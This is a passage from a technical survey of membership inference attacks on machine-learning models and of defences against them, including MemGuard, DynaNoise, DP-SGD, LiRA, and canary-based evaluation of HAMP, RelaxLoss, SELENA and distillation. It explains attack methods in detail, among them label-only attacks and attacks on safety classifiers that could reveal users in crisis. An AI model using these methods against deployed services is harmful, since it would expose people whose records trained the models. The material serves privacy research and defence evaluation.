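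Jia and colleagues published their models' training and test accuracies, which are enough to calculate how well the gap attack would have done. The last row of the table gives the result, which is the same with or without MemGuard.

| | Location | Texas hospitals | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on training records | 100% | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| Model's accuracy on new records | 60.3% | 51.6% | 72.0% |
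| Best attack in the study, no defence | 81.1% | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| Gap attack | 69.8% | 74.2% | 63.5% |

On two of the three datasets, this trivial attack would have matched the best attack in the study. The models were badly overfitted, and MemGuard did not reduce the overfitting.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, built stronger attacks from the same information. A model's answers tend to change less often under small alterations when the record was in its training data. The attacker makes many slightly altered copies of a record, for example by shifting an image a few pixels or flipping random entries in a table, and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. If it stays the same for many copies, the record is probably a member. The attacker sets the cut-off using a shadow model.

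For a simple model with two possible answers, this reveals exactly what the confidence score would have revealed. A logistic regression gives a confidence of σ(w·x + b), where x is the record, w and b are the model's learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The record's distance from the boundary where the answer changes is

distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence)/‖w‖.

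An attacker who can measure the distance can therefore compare the model's confidence in one record with its confidence in another. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship in neural networks, and their experiments supported this. The table shows attack accuracy on four datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. MemGuard did not change the results in the last two columns.

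| Dataset | Attack on scores, no defence | Attack on scores, MemGuard | Gap attack | Altered copies, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospitals | 84.0% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Retail purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

These attacks used 10,000 queries per record. A more efficient method, which searches directly for the boundary, matched the attack on scores on small photographs with about 2,500 queries, costing about $0.25 per record. Limiting the number of queries per user might not help, because an attacker can open several accounts. *TabPATE* (2026) applies a version of the method to models that receive private records as examples in their prompts.

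### Why the first tests missed this

Jia and colleagues considered attackers who knew about MemGuard. One rounded every score to a single decimal place to try to remove the noise. Another trained its classifier on both altered and genuine scores. Both attackers still relied on the scores, which were the only thing MemGuard controlled.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest using the gap attack as a check. The confidence scores reveal the model's predicted label, so an attack that uses them should never do much worse than the gap attack. If it does, as in the table above, the defence has disrupted that particular attack without removing the information about membership. They call this confidence masking.

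MemGuard appeared to protect privacy with almost no loss of utility because it hid one sign of memorisation and left the memorised records in the model. In the same study, only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, consistently reduced the leakage, and both substantially lowered accuracy. Combining differential privacy with a model already trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy. One milder way to limit overfitting, training on shifted copies of each image, raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened attacks that use confidence scores, but it strengthened the attack that uses shifted copies.

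The danger that answer-only attacks pose to individuals is less clear. On Jia and colleagues' location data, the gap attack would wrongly label 60% of non-members as members. If one candidate in ten were a member, only about 16% of the people it labelled as members would be members. The attacks with altered copies are more precise, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues mainly measured average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes another label-only attack, notes that earlier ones find few members at a low false-positive rate. Returning only the answer may therefore protect most people from being confidently identified as members, even though it does not prevent leakage.

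MemGuard still returns the scores, and attackers have since found better ways to use them. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, tested it on image services that also return an explanation of which pixels mattered most. The attacker masks those pixels in steps and records how the model's confidence changes. On a dataset of German traffic signs, with one of the seven explanation methods, the attack found 36% of members without a defence and 33% with MemGuard, at a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%. MemGuard therefore gave little protection in this case, though few services return both scores and explanations.

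Researchers have found the same weakness in defences that don't involve confidence scores. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a language model and whose vocabularies can reveal what text they were built from. Removing the most revealing pieces reduced one attack's AUC to 0.55, close to guessing, but it rose to 0.69 when the attacker took the removal into account.

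### DynaNoise

Adding noise to outputs remains attractive because it requires no retraining. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) proposes it for models that detect security flaws in software. Forough and Haddadi's *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2026) introduces DynaNoise, which adds more noise to the answers most likely to leak membership information.

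DynaNoise estimates that risk from the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For k possible answers with probabilities p₁ to p_k, it calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and R = 1 − H/log k.

R is close to 1 when one score is near 100% and 0 when all scores are equal. For scores of 96%, 3% and 1%, R is 0.83, while for 40%, 35% and 25% it is only 0.02. DynaNoise then adds random noise with variance σ₀²(1 + λR) to the logits. The operator chooses the base variance σ₀² and the weight λ, which sets how much extra noise confident answers receive. Finally, DynaNoise divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1, which makes the scores more even.

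Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. The table shows results for two of the six attacks, before and after adding the defence. The shadow-model attack resembles the one by Shokri and colleagues, and the likelihood-ratio attack is a simplified version of the one that Knolle and colleagues used.

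| Dataset | Model accuracy | Shadow-model attack | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% → 78.1% | 63.9% → 50.5% | 61.0% → 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% → 79.6% | 58.2% → 55.5% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% → 86.1% | 55.7% → 50.0% | 53.6% → 50.2% |

DynaNoise reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset and increased the time per query by only 1%. MemGuard, which runs a new search for every query, took 199 times as long as the undefended model, though this was still only 28 milliseconds. It also protected much less than in the original study, lowering the shadow-model attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only to 61.2% and leaving it unchanged on ImageNet-10. On SST-2, however, HAMP, which trains models to be less confident, scored better than DynaNoise on MIDPUT, Forough and Haddadi's own combined score for privacy and accuracy.

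None of these attackers adapted to DynaNoise. Forough and Haddadi trained all the attackers' shadow models without the defence. Two of the attacks used fixed cut-offs, and one of these attacks labelled a record a member if its top score was above 90%. The likelihood-ratio attack used three shadow models, compared with the 200 models in Knolle and colleagues' audit. DynaNoise also relies on attackers being unable to repeat a query many times, since they could then average out the noise. Forough and Haddadi suggest storing the first answer and returning it whenever the query is repeated, much as MemGuard does.

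An attacker who knew the temperature could undo that part of the defence exactly. With T = 2 and no noise, scores of 96%, 3% and 1% become about 78%, 14% and 8%. The top score falls below the 90% cut-off, so the fixed attack misses the record. But squaring the new scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 restores the originals. If noise has been added, the same calculation removes the effect of the temperature and leaves only the noise as protection. When Forough and Haddadi varied the settings one at a time, raising the temperature weakened the attacks more than raising either noise setting did. The near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 may therefore depend heavily on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

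Forough and Haddadi state that DynaNoise does not protect against label-only attacks. Random noise can change some answers, which might make attacks that use altered copies less efficient. But since accuracy barely fell, most answers probably stayed the same, and an attacker could make up for the noise with more queries.

### Noise on safety classifiers

Adding noise to confidence scores has different consequences when errors affect people in crisis. AI companies use safety classifiers to detect harmful requests and, increasingly, users in distress. Training a classifier to recognise a crisis requires real examples, so proving that someone's conversation was in the training data could expose their mental health problems.

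Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, attacked classifiers built from four language models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They concentrated on ambiguous conversations, which were the hardest for a separate classifier to label. A target model that labels such a conversation confidently has probably memorised it. At a false-positive rate of 5%, much higher than the usual 0.1%, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as showing distress, 3.5 times as many as a standard attack.

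As a defence, Hughes and colleagues added random noise to the classifiers' logits, drawn from a Laplace distribution whose scale, σ, sets the typical size of the noise. At scales up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifiers' accuracy by less than 1. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC against the smallest model fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The accuracy lost for a given gain in privacy varied substantially between models, and was lowest for those that had been most vulnerable. An operator would need to measure the trade-off for its own model before choosing a scale.

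One likely reason for the variation is how often a model is unsure. Unlike MemGuard, Laplace noise can change the answer. With two possible answers, the chance of this is

½ × e^(−m/σ) × (1 + m/(2σ)),

where m is the difference between the two logits. The table applies the formula to a conversation that the model considers unsafe.

| Model's confidence | Chance of changing to "safe", σ = 0.1 | Chance of changing to "safe", σ = 0.5 |
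|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically zero | 2% |
| 55% | 13% | 40% |

A model with many predictions near 50% would lose more accuracy than one with few. The errors would also occur mainly in ambiguous conversations, such as those where a user hints at self-harm without saying so. A small drop in overall accuracy could hide a much larger drop for those users.

Laplace noise is a standard tool of differential privacy, but it provides a guarantee only if there is a limit on how much one training record can change the output. The safety-classifier defence has no such limit. Hughes and colleagues also tested the noise against the original attack and did not simulate an attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries.

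The most promising result came from changing the training data. Developers with few examples of a crisis often repeat them during training. Including each example twice raised the attack's AUC on ambiguous conversations by an average of 0.11, and including it four times raised it by 0.14. Replacing the repeats with paraphrases written by another language model lowered the AUC by 0.08 and 0.10 compared with using each example once, and made the classifiers more accurate.

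## Image classifiers trained with differential privacy

DP-SGD changes the training procedure to put a provable limit on leakage, whereas rewriting the training data, as Hughes and colleagues did, can reduce leakage but without a proven limit. Researchers have most often measured how much accuracy DP-SGD loses on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. The photographs are not sensitive, but researchers have used the same 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing for a decade, so their results can be compared to see how much accuracy has improved and where the improvement came from.

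### How DP-SGD works

A neural network is trained in many small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient (one number per parameter) of the model's error on a batch of examples, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In ordinary training, one unusual example can have a large effect on a step.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version of DP-SGD that became standard. Each step has five parts:

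1. Pick a random batch. Every example has the same chance q = B/N of entering it, where B is the average batch size and N is the number of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (norm) is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
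5. Divide by B and update the model.

In symbols, the averaged gradient is

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. The noise is proportional to C, so it can hide a change of that size. Without clipping, a single gradient could be large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

### Adding up the privacy loss

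Every training step uses private data and so adds to ε. The proof assumes that the attacker sees the noisy result of each step. It also uses the random selection of batches, since an example that enters only 1% of them has no effect on the other 99%.

Simple addition greatly overstates the total loss, and even the best general theorem available in 2016 was loose. Abadi and colleagues replaced it with a "moments accountant". For a possible result o and neighbouring datasets D and D′, the privacy loss is

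c(o) = log(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]).

This varies with the random noise. The accountant computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λc), for many values of λ. These quantities add up across steps, and at the end the accountant converts their total into a guarantee with

δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε).

In one example, each batch held 1% of the data, σ was 4 and δ was 10⁻⁵. After 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, the older theorem gave ε = 9.34 and the accountant gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The accountant's figures were lower only because its proof was better, as the noise and the model were the same. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, ask researchers to report which accountant they used, because a newer one can make an old method look better.

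Published values of ε can also understate the privacy loss. Developers usually train many models on the same private data to find good settings, and most image studies do not count the privacy loss from that search. Most software also shuffles the data and cuts it into fixed batches, but ε is calculated as if every example entered each batch independently. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, cite work showing that the guarantee for shuffled batches can be weaker than the one developers report.

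### How large the noise is

For a model with d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

σ × C × √d / B.

The table applies this to a model with a million parameters, with σ = 1 and C = 1.

| Batch size | Greatest length of the averaged gradient | Typical length of the noise | Typical noise in any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

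At a batch size of 100, the noise added to the gradient is at least ten times as long as the gradient itself. At a batch size of 10,000, it is a tenth of the gradient's maximum length. The noise would be ten times as long at either batch size for a model with 100 million parameters, so many researchers expected large models to do badly.

Experiments have only partly confirmed this. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, shrank a network to about the size of a simpler model that had outperformed it, and its accuracy barely changed. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, compared networks of 16 and 40 layers. The smaller network was slightly better at ε = 1, but the larger was better at every weaker privacy guarantee they tested. The last column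 of the table suggests a reason. Adding parameters spreads noise over more directions without increasing it in any one of them, and random errors partly cancel over thousands of small steps.

Larger batches have a privacy cost too, because each example enters them more often. Abadi and colleagues proved that DP-SGD with T steps meets a given ε and δ if

σ ≥ c × q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant. Since q = B/N, the noise in each number of the averaged gradient, σC/B, can be as low as

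c × C × √(T × log(1/δ)) / (ε × N).

The batch size cancels out of the formula, but the formula holds only when ε is small compared with q²T. For 2,500 steps on CIFAR-10, q²T is 0.01 at a batch size of 100 and about 17 at 4,096. Small batches therefore fall outside the formula's range and need more noise than it gives, which is a reason to use large batches. De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they increased the batch size from 256 to 16,384.

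With ten times as many examples, the same privacy guarantee over the same number of training steps needs a tenth of the noise. This is why the models that Ziller and colleagues trained on small datasets lost the most accuracy.

### Computing cost

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which software can find without computing each example's gradient separately. DP-SGD needs the separate gradients so that it can clip each one. At four bytes per number, one gradient for a million-parameter model takes up 4 megabytes, so 10,000 of them take up 40 gigabytes. Software can save memory, though not computation, by processing a few examples at a time and keeping a running total of the clipped gradients.

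De and colleagues found that one update of a 50-layer network took about nine times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training. Private training also needed more passes through the data. Once batches were large, the best number of steps stayed roughly constant, so doubling the batch size doubled the computation. For their most accurate CIFAR-10 model trained without outside data, each update used about 16,384 images and 32 randomly shifted or flipped versions of each, which required more than 500,000 gradients. They averaged each image's 32 gradients before clipping, so the extra versions increased computing time without weakening the privacy guarantee.

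These costs fall on the developer during training. A finished DP model answers queries as quickly as an ordinary model of the same design.

### A decade of CIFAR-10 results

The table separates models trained only on CIFAR-10 from those first trained on other images without privacy protection. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. The last column gives the accuracy of a similar model without DP.

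| Study | Outside data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | None | 60.3 | 67.2 | – | – | 71 |
| De and colleagues | None | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | Over 95 |
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | – | 67 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | ImageNet, without labels | – | 92.7 | – | – | 95 |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | – |

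Abadi and colleagues' 2016 results on CIFAR-10 belong in the second group, although later papers often list them beside models trained from scratch. The team took the network's early layers from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs that they treated as public, and trained only the later layers with DP-SGD.

Four years later, neural networks trained from scratch still did worse than a much older technique. Tramèr and Boneh described each photograph with a fixed set of filters that respond to edges at different angles and scales. The filters aren't trained, so they use no privacy budget. A small network trained on their output reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3, compared with the previous best of 66.2% at ε = 7.53 for an ordinary network. The filters helped because DP-SGD works best with small steps, which let the noise average out, and models that started from the filters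 learned quickly even with small steps. An ordinary network needed about ten times as much private data to catch up.

De and colleagues achieved higher accuracy than the filters at ε = 3 and above, mostly by adapting standard training methods. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the rest of the batch. This is incompatible with DP-SGD because one person's image would affect other people's gradients. At ε = 8, a network without batch normalisation classified 50.8% of validation images correctly. Rescaling each image separately raised this to 66.3%, and a larger batch raised it to 70.0%. The largest later gain, from 71.2% to 78.4%, came from training on 16 altered versions of each photograph. Another group soon combined these methods with its own and reached 82.5% on the test images.

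Progress without outside data has since been modest. Mokhtari and colleagues credit the best such results to a method that first trains the network on images generated by random processes, which contain no one's data. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) updates only some of the model's parameters. Its highest CIFAR-10 accuracy is 72.8%, above the 68.5% it lists for basic DP-SGD but below De and colleagues' 81.4%.

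*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. However, its guarantee covers only the images, not their labels. This matters more for medical datasets, where the label is often the diagnosis, than for photographs of objects such as ships.

The gain from pretraining on outside data is larger than any of these. At ε = 1, pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs, raised De and colleagues' accuracy from 56.8% to 94.7%. The gain is even larger when ImageNet is the private dataset. A network trained on it from scratch at ε = 8 classified 32.4% of images correctly, while one pretrained on four billion other images reached 84.4% at ε = 1 and 88.5% without DP.

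### Whether public data is public

In *Position* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling these pretrained models private. People post information online for a particular purpose, such as a contact address on a research paper, and other people post things about them without asking. ImageNet itself contains pictures of children and nudity. A model can memorise such material during pretraining, but DP-SGD protects only the private records used later for fine-tuning. If the finished model reveals someone's web page, the developer can only answer that the page was not in the dataset considered worth protecting.

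The usual reply is that the guarantee is accurate for the data it covers. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with DP-SGD protects its patients, and if anyone can already download the original model, the hospital's version probably adds little risk for the people whose web data trained the original. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the guarantee is rigorous but object to the label "privacy-preserving", which most people would take to cover everyone whose data the model was trained on.

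The reply is weaker when the pretraining data is not public. De and colleagues pretrained their best ImageNet models on JFT-4B, an internal dataset, so releasing such a model could expose people whose pictures had never been gathered in one public place. They acknowledge that pretraining adds privacy risks if the data is sensitive. Private records can also slip into the supposedly separate pretraining dataset. In an early version of their work, De and colleagues removed copies of ImageNet's test images from another pretraining set but left in copies of its training images, which DP-SGD was supposed to protect. They corrected this and repeated the experiments.

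Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use after a clear explanation of the risk. Pretraining on artificial images avoids the problem. Some developers of language models have instead applied DP to all of pretraining, which substantially reduced accuracy.

A separate objection is that every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, whereas real private data may have no such public counterpart. A model pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats, for example, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it to recognise them in smaller pictures. To test this objection, Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, trained models on two medical datasets. The table shows AUCs for grading diabetic eye disease from 35,126 retinal photographs.

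| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Fixed filters and a small network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Pretraining helped even though ImageNet's everyday photographs look nothing like retinas. But the best published model without DP scores 0.95, so the gap remains much larger than on CIFAR-10, where it nearly closed. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, fixed filters with no public data scored 0.78 and a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.79. Several of De and colleagues' techniques also did not help on medical images. For example, training on altered copies of each image generally made the retinal models worse. A hospital therefore cannot use CIFAR-10 results to predict how much performance its own models would lose under DP.

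Tramèr and colleagues also point out that most of the largest pretrained models are too big to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their own data to a company's server, where DP-SGD does not protect it.

### Rare cases and memorisation

Better training methods have reduced the loss of accuracy, but some of it may be unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* gives the best-known argument for this. Knolle and colleagues used his theory to explain their findings on medical records.

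Feldman notes that many datasets have a "long tail" of rare types. Most photographs of cats may look alike, but a few show unusual breeds or angles, and some types appear only once in the training data. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish a meaningless oddity from the only sample of a type that will appear again. If the tail is long enough, a good share of these single examples represent types that will recur, so a model that memorises their labels will do better on new images than one that ignores them. Differential privacy restricts this kind of memorisation.

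DP limits how much one training photograph can change a model's predictions. Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph would label it correctly 10% of the time. With δ close to zero, a model trained with the photograph can label it correctly at most e^ε × 10% of the time, which is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 there is practically no limit. Three similar photographs at ε = 1 have the same combined limit as one at ε = 3, which is 96%.

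Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much of the accuracy loss is inherent. At ε = 8, DP hardly restricts memorisation, yet De and colleagues' network trained from scratch was about 14 points less accurate than one without DP. Most of that gap must come from the way DP-SGD learns, and better methods might close it. At ε = 1 the restriction is severe, but the pretrained model still reached 94.7% accuracy. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, because ImageNet already included many unusual cats and ships, so the model no longer had to learn them from single private photographs. Pretraining cannot help in this way with rare diseases that no public dataset covers.

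### Larger losses for smaller groups

If DP mainly suppresses what a model learns from rare examples, it should reduce accuracy more for people from small groups. In their 2019 paper *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found this effect in models trained on several kinds of data, including faces. A model that identified gender from photographs was less accurate for darker-skinned faces even without DP, and training it with DP-SGD widened the gap.

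Clipping and noise in DP-SGD both make a model less accurate on small groups. The model quickly learns to handle common examples, so their gradients become short and clipping doesn't change them. Examples from a small group often keep producing long gradients because the model still gets them wrong. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 10 is cut to a tenth of its size. The noise reduces accuracy further because a group with few examples in each batch contributes only a weak signal to the total gradient.

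Overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. In a hypothetical test where 5% of patients belong to a minority group, if accuracy fell by 20 points for them and by 1 point for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by less than 2 points. The groups that lose the most accuracy may also have the most to gain from privacy protection, like the Medicaid patients in Knolle and colleagues' emergency records. De and colleagues warn that any real use of their method would need careful checks for such differences, particularly when the dataset is unbalanced.

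### A lower limit on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk studied how little noise DP-SGD can use before a strong attacker can reliably detect one person's record. Their main result covers a single pass through shuffled data, split into M batches, so that each record appears in exactly one update. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows everyone else's clipped gradients. The proof also assumes the worst case for privacy, in which the target's gradient has the maximum length that clipping allows.

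The attacker subtracts everything already known from each update. What remains is M random numbers, and if the target took part, one of them is shifted upwards by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M purely random numbers is usually no more than about √(2 ln M). If the shift is bigger than that, the target's number tends to stand out, and the attacker only has to check whether the largest number is suspiciously high. So either

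σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the attack works well. Ertan and van Dijk measure its success with κ, the greatest distance between the attacker's possible error rates and those of random guessing. It is 0 for perfect privacy and cannot exceed 0.71. If σ is below the threshold, then

κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is 0.29. If the noise is below this threshold, the attacker can detect at least half of all members while misidentifying at most 12% of non-members as members. The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow, and is still 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images in batches of 256. The same threshold applies when examples enter batches independently, although the lower limit on κ is then about a third smaller.

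Ertan and van Dijk trained a network for 25 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Its accuracy was 82.2% without DP and 43.4% with noise at the threshold. But they chose most of the training settings for a network without noise and kept them fixed, so a better-tuned network would probably lose less accuracy. With batches of 512, accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%, even though the noise threshold was higher.

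The result also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Meeting the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. At σ = 0.29, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Developers who want a single-digit ε already use far more noise than the threshold requires. De and colleagues' best setting for a 16-layer network at ε = 8, with batches of 4,096, was σ = 3, more than six times the threshold for that batch size. Their 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with the bound, which does not show how much higher accuracy could go at the same ε.

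The bound matters more to developers who run DP-SGD with very little noise as an empirical defence. If the noise is below the threshold, they cannot claim a strong guarantee, although the model may still resist attackers who never see the individual updates.

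## Five defences tested again with stronger attacks

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared low-noise DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with five other empirical defences. The five leaked 7 to 55 times as much as a standard test suggested, and DP-SGD leaked much less than they did at similar accuracy.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership attack labels a record a member of the training set if the model's error on it is low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 model that was 92% accurate. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, which should have been the most likely members.

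Using one confidence threshold for every photograph fails because some are easier to classify than others. A model can classify an ordinary cat photograph outside its training data with near certainty, yet be less confident about an unusual one it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in most attacks that apply one threshold to every record.

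The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, adjusts for each record's difficulty:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that some include the target record and others do not.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values close to 100% and makes the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve.
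3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model, and compare how well its score fits each distribution.

The comparison is the ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker labels the record a member. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms. The table shows two hypothetical photographs, with a variance of 1 throughout.

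| | Ordinary cat | Cat in an odd pose |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ with the photograph in training | 6 | 4 |
| Average φ without it | 5.5 | −1 |
| Target model's φ | 6 (99.8% confident) | 3 (95% confident) |
| Λ | 1.1 | About 1,800 |

The odd cat is almost certainly a member of the training set, even though the model is more confident about the ordinary cat. Any good model would be more confident about the ordinary cat, so that confidence is almost no evidence of membership.

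By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test on the same score can find more members than LiRA's likelihood-ratio test at a given false-positive rate, provided the two score distributions are correct. LiRA can fall short of this when the scores do not follow a bell curve. Even so, it found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

### The most exposed record

Carlini and colleagues also objected to judging attacks by average accuracy, and recommended using the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead. Suppose one attack identifies a particular 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does any real harm.

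Aerni and colleagues point out that this measure is still an average, because it gives the share of all members that an attacker finds. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset D with |D| records, every attack against it satisfies

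true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records, the difference is at most 0.002 percentage points. The defence passes the standard test even though it completely exposes one person, and it appears to improve as the dataset grows.

Real models have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training photographs. LiRA found about 4% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then calculated the true-positive and false-positive rates for each photograph separately, by comparing the models trained with it and without it. For the most exposed photograph, the true-positive rate was 99.9% at the same false-positive rate. The most exposed photographs were often mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual (a boat on land).

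### Testing with canaries

Training 20,000 models for every defence would take far too much computation. Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 canaries, records designed to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They trained 64 models per defence and included each canary in the training data of a random half of them. This gave 16,000 guesses about non-members, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 16 false alarms.

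The choice of canaries strongly affects the result. With the 500 most exposed real photographs, the attack on undefended models found only 63% of members, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. With 500 photographs given random wrong labels, the attack's success rate was close to the 99.9% for the single most exposed photograph. Good canaries also have to be unrelated to one another. A model trained on many pictures of boats on land would learn that boats can be on land instead of memorising each picture. No general rule can predict random labels, so the model has to memorise them one by one.

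### The five defences

**HAMP** trains a model to be less confident. It also replaces the confidence scores the model returns with random ones that keep the possible answers in the same order. This disrupts LiRA, which relies on genuine scores. Aerni and colleagues therefore used a label-only attack with 18 versions of each photograph. It found almost three times as many members as LiRA across ordinary photographs.

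**RelaxLoss** prevents a model from fitting its training data too closely. When the average error on a batch falls below a set level, it adjusts the model to raise the error again. RelaxLoss does not disguise the scores, so the researchers used ordinary LiRA.

**SELENA** trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a "student" model to copy their predictions. For each training photograph, the student copies only the predictions of teachers that were not trained on it. SELENA's designers proved that these teachers' predictions about a photograph do not reveal whether it was in the training data.

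However, the proof does not account for similar photographs. Suppose a picture of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", and the data include a near-identical picture. Teachers that were not trained on the second picture may have learned the wrong label from the first, and they pass it on to the student. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries without added copies, but 52.7% when the researchers added a correctly labelled copy of each to the training data of a random half of the models. When every model's training data included a copy with the same wrong label, the figure was 99.7%, though Aerni and colleagues do not consider that test entirely realistic. CIFAR-10 does contain similar pairs with different labels, such as two closely matching pictures of birds, one of which is labelled "airplane".

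**Data-free distillation** also trains a student to copy a teacher, but only on artificial images. The teacher's outputs can still pass on what it memorised, although some researchers have argued that the method protects privacy because the artificial images do not look like the private ones. LiRA found 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries, even though the student was not trained on any real photographs or their labels.

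**Self-supervised learning**, which was not designed as a privacy defence, first trains a network without labels to produce similar internal descriptions of altered copies of the same photograph. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those descriptions. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. Wrong labels do not affect the first stage, so they used photographs from ImageNet as canaries. Their attack measured how closely the network's descriptions of altered copies of a photograph matched.

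The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The standard test used LiRA on ordinary photographs.

| Defence | Canaries | Accuracy | Standard test | Canary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mislabelled | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | Mislabelled | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Mislabelled | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Mislabelled, with copies | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
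| Data-free distillation | Mislabelled | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
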